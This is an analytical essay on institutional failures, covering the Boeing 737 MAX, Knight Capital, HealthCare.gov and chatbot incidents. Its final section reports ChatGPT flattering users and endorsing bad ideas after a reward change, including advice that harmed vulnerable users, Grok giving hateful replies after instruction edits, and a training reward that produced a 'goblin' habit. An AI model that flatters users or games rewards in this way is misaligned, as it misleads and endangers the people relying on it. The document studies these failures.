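Supporters of delegation argue that the regulator could not do the work alone because it has too few specialists and knows less about each design than the people who made it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of experts from regulators and NASA, gives this argument some support. The panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. But the FAA's ignorance was partly a result of its own "limited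 involvement", which the panel also blamed, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). A regulator that delegates most of the work may also lose the skill to judge it.

The representatives had a conflict of interest because their careers depended on the company whose work they were checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to act in the FAA's interest, although not all broke a rule. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it.

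Even so, a representative asked in 2015 about the reliance on one sensor, and a representative raised another concern, about false readings, after the test flight in 2016. Delegation had put someone with the right knowledge in a position to notice these problems. The FAA never heard the concerns because they went to colleagues at Boeing, who did not pass them on. This is close to Vaughan's structural secrecy, except that some Boeing staff also deliberately played down MCAS.

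Hiring more government engineers would not necessarily have solved the problem, because FAA management could overrule them. FAA specialists objected that debris from a broken engine could damage the cable controlling the MAX's rudder. At least 18 officials recommended against accepting the design. FAA management accepted it anyway, on the grounds that the certification had followed the agency's rules and procedures.

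### Did executives choose cost over safety?

Many people reject a systems explanation. They think Boeing's executives put cost and schedule ahead of safety, and that a diagram showing faults at every level lets each executive blame someone else. Teal's defence illustrates this concern. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, but he supervised none of them: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

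Plenty of evidence points to production pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Leverkuhn called the clock an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one type of electronics testing to save money. The next year, managers rejected an extra check on airspeed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. When colleagues discussed the possibility of such training in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, asked for a meeting about safety and suggested stopping production, as the military would. According to Pierson, the general manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

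Barkett and colleagues' "amoral calculator", who knowingly breaks a safety norm for gain, fits Boeing better than NASA. The 2013 minutes show people weighing a fuller description of MCAS against its cost. But the documents do not show that anyone expected the aircraft to crash, and the engineer who mentioned a "large mistrim" did not seem to think it likely. People at Boeing knowingly withheld information that would have cost money to disclose, which is serious but different from knowingly accepting hundreds of deaths.

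A systems explanation need not excuse anyone. The control structure shows what each person was supposed to control, and the people at the top have the most power to change that structure. Boeing's senior managers could have required a new safety analysis after every redesign, or let the representatives report directly to the FAA. This view shifts some responsibility from the pilots to the executives. But the critics are right that investigators who ask only how to improve the system may never ask who knew what, which a court must establish before it can convict anyone.

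### What the courts decided

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, so the plea never led to a conviction. In May 2025 the department made another deal with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, provide $444.5 million for the victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

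O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He thought the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but ruled that he had no authority to refuse it. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing (WTOP News, 2026, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*). An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The criminal case is over unless the Supreme Court intervenes. Civil trials continue, with a third jury preparing in August to decide damages for the Ethiopian crash (Wood, 2026, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*).

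No senior executive has stood trial. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the second crash, said there could be no "meaningful accountability without a trial" (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*). Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families had supported the deal.

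One ruling did address what would have happened if Boeing had told the truth. To have rights under a federal law on crime victims, the families had to show that Boeing's conduct had directly harmed their relatives, and O'Connor accepted that it had. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, summarises their argument that if the FAA had known about MCAS, it would have required training that would have prevented both crashes. O'Connor's finding supports the institutional explanation because it traces the deaths to a decision that particular people could have made differently. But he made it in a dispute over victims' rights, and no jury considered it in a criminal trial.

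### The reforms and the door plug

The FAA treated the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues to resolve before the MAX could return to service. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The agency also required the simulator training that Boeing had worked to avoid.

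The following month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The law also lets the FAA approve or reject the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and penalises supervisors who interfere with them. These measures address two of the gaps in the table, those between the FAA and Boeing and between the software and its sensor.

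On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and that someone had closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded opening it, so no inspector knew to check it. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

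The accident shows how narrow the reforms were. The new certification rules mostly concern design, whereas the fault was in how Boeing had built the aircraft, so the accident is not evidence that the rules failed. Pierson had warned about quality in the same factory in 2018, but Congress had concentrated on certification, where the failure had been most visible. The accident happened two days before Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire, so three years under threat of prosecution had not been enough to make the company's factory controls reliable.

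The old pressure on Boeing's representatives also seems to have continued after the reforms. In September 2025, according to Newsmax, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some connected with the door plug, and for interfering with the independence of safety officials. The sum is about what Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft if the FAA had originally required simulator training.

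## Knight Capital and HealthCare.gov: control lost in minutes and regained in weeks

Boeing and the FAA had more than four months after the first 737 MAX crash to prevent the second. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, when its software made millions of unintended trades. Fourteen months later the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance, and only six people managed to choose a plan on the first day. That failure lasted about two months, long enough for the government to reorganise the project and repair the site.

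### Eight servers and a retired function

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. A system called SMARS took each customer's "parent" order and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the accident and settled with Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault built up over nine years:

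1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the SMARS servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked properly.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.
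4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

On that server the flag still switched on Power Peg, and Power Peg no longer had a working counter to stop it.

Between 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

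Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software fault, but here it left the old code on those servers too, and further orders activated it.

The 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it would have to buy those shares back. The loss on these positions averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent. Some other investors therefore paid more or received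 less than they should have, while others gained.

### What an automatic stop would have changed

Of the four conditions for control, the model failed first. By the end of July, Knight's staff believed that all eight servers had the new code, and nobody knew what Power Peg would do without its counter. Observation failed next, because nobody read the emails. Knight's main risk display also depended on someone watching it, did not show the limits for each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight could still act by disconnecting SMARS, but it had no procedure for when to do so, and staff looked for the fault while the orders continued.

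Knight did have a goal, and had even put a number on it. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop anything. The two positions together came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of

$6,650 million / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second.

At that rate, the account would have reached its limit in less than a second. Even at a tenth of that rate, which may be more accurate for the first few minutes, it would have taken about eight seconds.

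A hard stop at $2 million might have been impractical, because the account also held positions from other sources and could have exceeded the limit on a normal day. But a much looser limit would still have helped. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its accidental positions, so at the same rate, stopping at $100 million would have limited the loss to about $7 million. Stopping SMARS would have delayed customers' orders, but the delay would have been minor compared with Knight's losses.

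The causes fit Perrow's idea of a normal accident well. Four decisions, none obviously dangerous, combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and the system was so tightly coupled that staff could not work out what was happening in time. The size of the loss is harder to blame on the system's structure, because an automatic limit would have contained it whatever the cause. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies. An SEC rule in effect from 2011 required brokers to block orders that would take the whole firm over a preset limit. Knight reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

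Knight also had a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The accident therefore passes the counterfactual test, because Knight had the information and the power to install a general limit. A second look at the eight servers would probably have been enough to prevent the accident. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

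### HealthCare.gov before the launch

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the federal government to run an insurance market for every state that did not set up its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), was responsible for the work from 2011. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2016) interviewed 86 people about the project and searched about 2.5 million documents. It considered the lack of a clear leader the most serious of many mistakes.

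When the investigators asked who had led the project, several staff named posts that nobody had filled. They named four different divisions when asked which one had led it. The White House's chief information officer had recommended a single chief executive in late 2011. In early 2013 CMS gave the task to its chief operating officer, who already had a large job, and did not formally announce the appointment, though staff said later that "the group sort of knew".

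Without a leader, nobody stopped the changes to requirements. CMS was still writing policy while its main contractor, CGI Federal, was writing software, and until early 2013 CMS did not know how many states would use the site. CGI used "agile" development, working in cycles of about two weeks so that the customer could adjust the plan after seeing each piece, but CMS often changed its requirements mid-cycle. A board was supposed to approve the changes but frequently cancelled its meetings. From February 2012 CGI warned in weekly reports that late decisions were delaying the work.

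In 2010 a small team had taken three months to build a simpler site, where visitors could look at insurance plans but not buy them. Staff said afterwards that this success may also have led them to underestimate the full site. Merton includes this kind of error in his list of reasons for surprise.

CMS received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. The consulting firm TurningPoint sent 11 highly critical reports, but CMS showed them only to technical staff. Another consulting firm, McKinsey, recommended a single leader, but CMS showed those findings only to senior officials. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. But as the problems grew, technical staff also deliberately avoided reporting bad news, partly because they expected to succeed in the end and partly because they had no time to answer questions. CGI's managers later said they should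 have gone directly to the head of CMS.

In July 2013 one of the simpler parts of the site, the one for creating accounts early, failed with 105 defects. CMS then increased its technical staff on the project from 51 to 111 and dropped several features. On 26 September, tests showed that the site could handle far fewer people than planned, and CMS asked a contractor to double the site's computing capacity within 72 hours. CMS never finished testing whether the parts worked together.

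Even so, CMS's leaders never seriously discussed a delay. Some staff thought the site legally had to open on 1 October, but the law required only that insurance cover begin by 1 January 2014. Others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CMS had previously opened its website for Medicare's prescription drug benefit three weeks late. A short delay would have spared the public a bad launch, but the same divided organisation would still have been running the project.

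On 1 October, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours. Officials blamed the traffic, but the software was also inefficient. It sometimes sent the database more than 100 requests for an operation that needed one or two.

The worst bottleneck was the system for creating accounts. QSSI, the contractor that built it, had not known that every visitor would have to use it. QSSI expected many people to compare plans without an account, using a separate tool, and thought CMS had increased the load by postponing that tool. CMS officials later confirmed that the tool would have required an account. QSSI and CMS understood the same system differently, like the groups that each thought another was testing the Milstar software.

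### Finding out what was wrong

For more than two weeks, the government did not know why the site was failing. A budget dispute had shut down much of the federal government on the day of the launch, leaving some of the offices involved with about a third of their staff. Smith (2023), one of the outside experts brought in to help, recalls that the shutdown also kept them away until 17 October.

*Obama's Trauma Team* (Brill, 2014), a TIME magazine article, describes near-daily meetings at which the only way to tell President Obama whether the site was up was to open a laptop and try it. Notes from one meeting give the site's capacity as 100,000 simultaneous users, but Todd Park, the White House's chief technology officer, told a newspaper it was 50,000, and a member of the repair team later put it at "maybe a few thousand". On 17 October Obama was considering whether to abandon the site and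 start again.

The next day Park took Smith and a few other technologists to meet the people running the project. They went from office to office, hearing first from officials who knew the enrolment figures and only later from engineers who knew the software. By evening they had learned that nobody on the project team could see live data on server performance.

Around midnight, at CGI's office in Virginia, they proposed installing a commercial monitoring tool on some of the servers without going through the normal release process. A CMS official learned by phone that the agency already had licences for the tool, and agreed. Within moments, the delays and errors appeared on a screen in the conference room. CMS had therefore lacked a basic means of control for the first 18 days, although it already had the licences and could have installed the tool in an evening.

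### Repairing the site

On 22 October HHS announced that Jeff Zients, a businessman and former deputy director of the White House budget office, would lead the repair, working with Park. CMS made QSSI responsible for coordinating the other contractors. Advisers had suggested such a coordinator before the launch, but CMS's technical leaders believed CMS was already doing the job.

Mikey Dickerson, an engineer on the repair team who had worked at Google, held the first of its daily meetings on 24 October. According to TIME's *Obama's Trauma Team*, the team met at 10:00 and 18:30 seven days a week, usually for about 45 minutes. A phone line connected the sites around the clock. Dickerson posted rules on the wall. The first was that the meetings were for solving problems and people could shift blame elsewhere. Another, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Management improvements fixed*, was that the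 people who knew most about an issue should speak, whatever their rank. TIME also reports that when an engineer volunteered the probable cause of an outage, Dickerson called for a round of applause.

These habits resemble those on the aircraft carriers. At HealthCare.gov, managers also assigned work by skill, regardless of whether a person worked for CMS or a contractor. The board that approved changes began meeting daily and put the most useful repairs first. The team decided to repair the existing software because rebuilding it would take too long. CMS also hired separate groups to build replacements for three important parts, in case the originals failed again.

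The table shows the results, from CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013) of 1 December.

| Measure | Before | End of November |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the site was working | 43 per cent (week to 2 November) | 95 per cent |
| Average response time | 8 seconds (late October) | Under 1 second |
| Pages that failed | About 6 per cent (October) | About 0.75 per cent |

The fall in errors made a large difference because each applicant had to get through many pages. If an application took 30 pages and failures were independent, the chance of finishing without an error would have risen from about 16 per cent (0.94³⁰) to about 80 per cent (0.9925³⁰), though about one applicant in five would still have met an error.

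CMS also said that the site could now handle 50,000 people at once, whereas the inspector general put the figure at more than 35,000. Just before Christmas, on the last day to sign up for cover starting in January, the site had 49,156 simultaneous users at one point, although CMS could make visitors wait when the site was overloaded.

The main repair was finished about six weeks after the experts' first visit and two months after the launch. By the end of the first enrolment period in March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. In February, though, the site still could not resolve 2.6 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match government records, and CMS had postponed a website for small businesses until autumn. The estimated value of the six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million, partly because CMS had added work. CMS also had to pay CGI to correct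 defects, because the contract covered CGI's costs regardless of the quality of its work.

### Failure speed and response time

At HealthCare.gov the government took 18 days to get live data, three weeks to appoint a new manager and two months to make the site work for most people. This was fast for a government agency, but Knight's accident was over in 45 minutes. If Knight had called in equally good engineers at 9:30, the best they could have done was switch SMARS off.

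Someone at Knight therefore had to decide before the market opened when trading should stop, and either program a limit or give staff a clear instruction. An organisation can still control a tightly coupled system this way, but it must make the important decisions in advance, when nothing seems wrong and other work is more urgent.

Coupling also affects whether people can learn by trial and error. The HealthCare.gov team went from three or four software releases in October to 25 in November, according to TIME, and some attempts failed. A bad release might take the site down for a while, but the team could try again. Knight also tried to repair a live system, but one wrong guess spread the fault to seven more servers.

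Time alone is not enough, however. Knight had nine years to delete Power Peg and ten months to learn from its earlier loss, and CMS had two years of written warnings, but both wasted that time. CMS reorganised only after the site had failed in public and the president had become involved. This partly supports the structural explanation, because the pressure to open on time had outweighed every warning until then.

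The repair is nevertheless some of the best evidence so far for the institutional explanation. The law, the website and most of the contractors stayed the same, while the way people worked together changed and the results improved greatly. But the project also gained some very able engineers, more hardware and the president's attention. CMS's charts show almost no software fixes in the first full week of November, when the share of time the site was working rose from 43 to 72 per cent. More reliable equipment may explain much of that rise, since failures at a data centre had taken the site down for 24 and 36 hours in late October. We therefore cannot tell how much the meetings and rules contributed. The people who praised them to the inspector general already knew that the repair had worked.

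The comparison also does not isolate the effect of speed, because the two failures differed in how much of the harm could be undone. People who could not enrol in October could apply by phone or try again in December and still have insurance from January, and CMS extended the deadline by nine days. Knight had no similar way to undo its losses. The O-ring problem developed slowly enough for NASA to study it for years, but the crew could not be saved once the joint failed on *Challenger*.

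## Chatbots that changed in ways their makers did not intend

The team that repaired HealthCare.gov could release a fix, watch the result and try again. AI companies update their chatbots in much the same way, and can usually restore an earlier version if an update goes wrong. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

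An error can enter a chatbot at three points:

- Training sets the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. Changing them takes more training, so the quickest remedy is to bring back an older model.
- Instructions are text that the company adds to every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company can rewrite them in minutes.
- Serving covers the computers and software that run the model and deliver its answers. A fault here can spoil the answers of a perfectly good model.

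### What OpenAI changed

The April update altered the training of GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it should not. Three days later the company gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

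To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes that made more use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

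### How approval turns into flattery

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone asking for flattery. A user asks whether a bad business idea is good, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. Two signals score each answer out of 10. The main signal measures accuracy and usefulness, and the other measures how much users like the answer.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
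|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 8 | 3 |
| User approval | 5 | 9 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 80 per cent | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 40 per cent | 6.2 | 6.6 |

The flattering answer gets the higher weighted total once the weight of the main signal falls below four ninths (about 44 per cent). The underlying scores for each answer do not change, and the engineers who changed the weights may only have wanted to listen to users more.

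Training can turn this narrow lead into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Applied to a choice between two answers, their formula is

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × gap),

where the gap is the flattering answer's total minus the frank answer's, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model flatters 20 per cent of the time before this training, so the odds are 1 to 4. With the new weights the gap is 0.4. If β is 2, the model will flatter 36 per cent of the time, and if β is 5, 65 per cent. With the old weights the gap was −3.2, and even the weaker training would have cut flattery to about one answer in 2,400.

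The formula only amplifies preferences already in the ratings, so it increases flattery only if raters prefer flattering answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people in total, participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

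Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly than OpenAI, as agreement with a user's false belief. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. The effect almost disappeared when a model would nearly always give the same answer whatever the user believed. They propose that developers counter the problem during training by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, and they calculated the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing.

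### Why OpenAI released the update

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company then ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users, and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules for its models discouraged flattery and its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

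The A/B test could not easily have caught this fault. It measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to produce answers that users liked. If users like flattery, a flattering model will pass such a test. This is a common-cause failure, because the same bias affected both the training and the test meant to catch its mistakes.

Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but, like Roger Boisjoly before the *Challenger* launch, had no figures to support their concern. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and its favourable figures, and released the update because users had reacted positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

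OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less favourable account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team had said the new version felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Four employees said the version also did well in the A/B test because people were more likely to come back to it daily. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal record of testing, but then OpenAI's post understates what its staff knew.

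The release passes the counterfactual test. OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts before the launch and could have delayed the update to investigate them. It could also have measured sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI spent two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore an earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users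 had the older version by late Tuesday, five days after the release began.

The sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in the *Times*, identify it as one from late March, which OpenAI kept because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) names a version from November 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, so if the *Times* is right, OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery but knowingly left some of it in place.

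OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress.

Some of the advice was dangerous. One Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a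 crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases, which are more relevant to the versions before and after it. The cases also do not prove that flattery caused the crises, because some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. By March 2026 the company was telling investors about 14 California lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for injuries or suicides, according to a CNBC report cited in InsideHook's *OpenAI Won't Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot*.

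### Correcting the correction

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if users liked the model. Its next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and flattered users less. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

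Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI now had better tests, but also a strong commercial reason to make the chatbot more agreeable again.

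Later updates brought other complaints. By early 2026 users objected that ChatGPT told them to "take a breath" when they only wanted information, and OpenAI toned this down in March, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026). On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated the free version to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

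These swings look a little like those of the thermostat with a slow sensor, except that each correction affected a different quality. The October update also differs from the one in April 2025 because OpenAI measured the errors and published them on the day of the release, so it knowingly accepted them.

### Grok and its instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network. In May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Gizmodo, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic.

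xAI already had a review process for such changes, but someone had got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change within two days and promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

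Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had restored some old instructions by mistake. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. Grok often gave hateful replies to hateful posts. xAI found the lines responsible by testing different versions of the instructions.

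Knight Capital had also lost control of its system when an update revived Power Peg, old code it had stopped using. But Power Peg was harmless when Knight wrote it, whereas xAI wrote its old instructions to get provocative answers. xAI did not intend its chatbot to praise Hitler, but it had told the chatbot to offend people, so some offensive answers were predictable.

xAI's staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, while users were spreading screenshots of Grok's replies. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so at least three hours passed between the first sign and the shutdown. This is a poor result for a company that had promised constant monitoring in May, especially because switching Grok off did not require anyone to know the cause.

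The instructions may not have been the only cause. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem by changing them, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative, 2025). Daily Dot reported that users had found strange replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the update that xAI blamed. If Musk was right, part of the problem came from training, and removing a few lines from the instructions could only reduce it.

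Publishing the instructions did not give outsiders a reliable check either. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and the software developer Simon Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the copy's history.

### Claude and its servers

Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers in August and September 2025 although their training had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three faults in serving:

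1. From 5 August the company sent some requests to servers that it had set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic shared out the traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers.
2. On 25 August a wrong setting made some servers insert unlikely characters into answers, such as Thai script in a reply to an English question.
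3. In late August Anthropic rewrote the software that chooses each next word. The new version triggered a hidden fault in another program, which could discard the most probable word.

The third fault illustrates Perrow's interactive complexity. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a smaller problem. Its engineers later removed the workaround because they thought they had solved that problem properly. They did not know that it had also been hiding the deeper fault. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

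Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. Its own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day.

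Anthropic corrected the second fault on 2 September, but did not finish correcting the first until 18 September, more than six weeks after it began. During this period, about 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same person tended to go to the wrong kind too, so some people had a much worse experience than the average user.

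### Two cases from 2026

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, for different reasons. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company first lowered how much the model reasoned by default before answering, because long delays made the program seem frozen. This was a deliberate choice of speed over quality, which Anthropic reversed after 34 days because users preferred quality.

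A second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A programming error made it delete reasoning at every later step, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had done things. The error got past human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. The company needed over a week to find the cause and fixed it 15 days after the release. Afterwards, it gave the faulty code to two of its models for review, and the newer one found the error.

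The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but wider tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in quality on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Users had again noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it, even though it had promised more sensitive tests after the faults of 2025.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often, a habit that began in training. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to check for it. The increase did not seem alarming, so OpenAI did not find the cause until the word became much more common in a later model, GPT-5.4.

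OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training one of its optional personalities, called "Nerdy". The reward was meant to encourage playful language, but it also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit spread to other personalities, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training examples.

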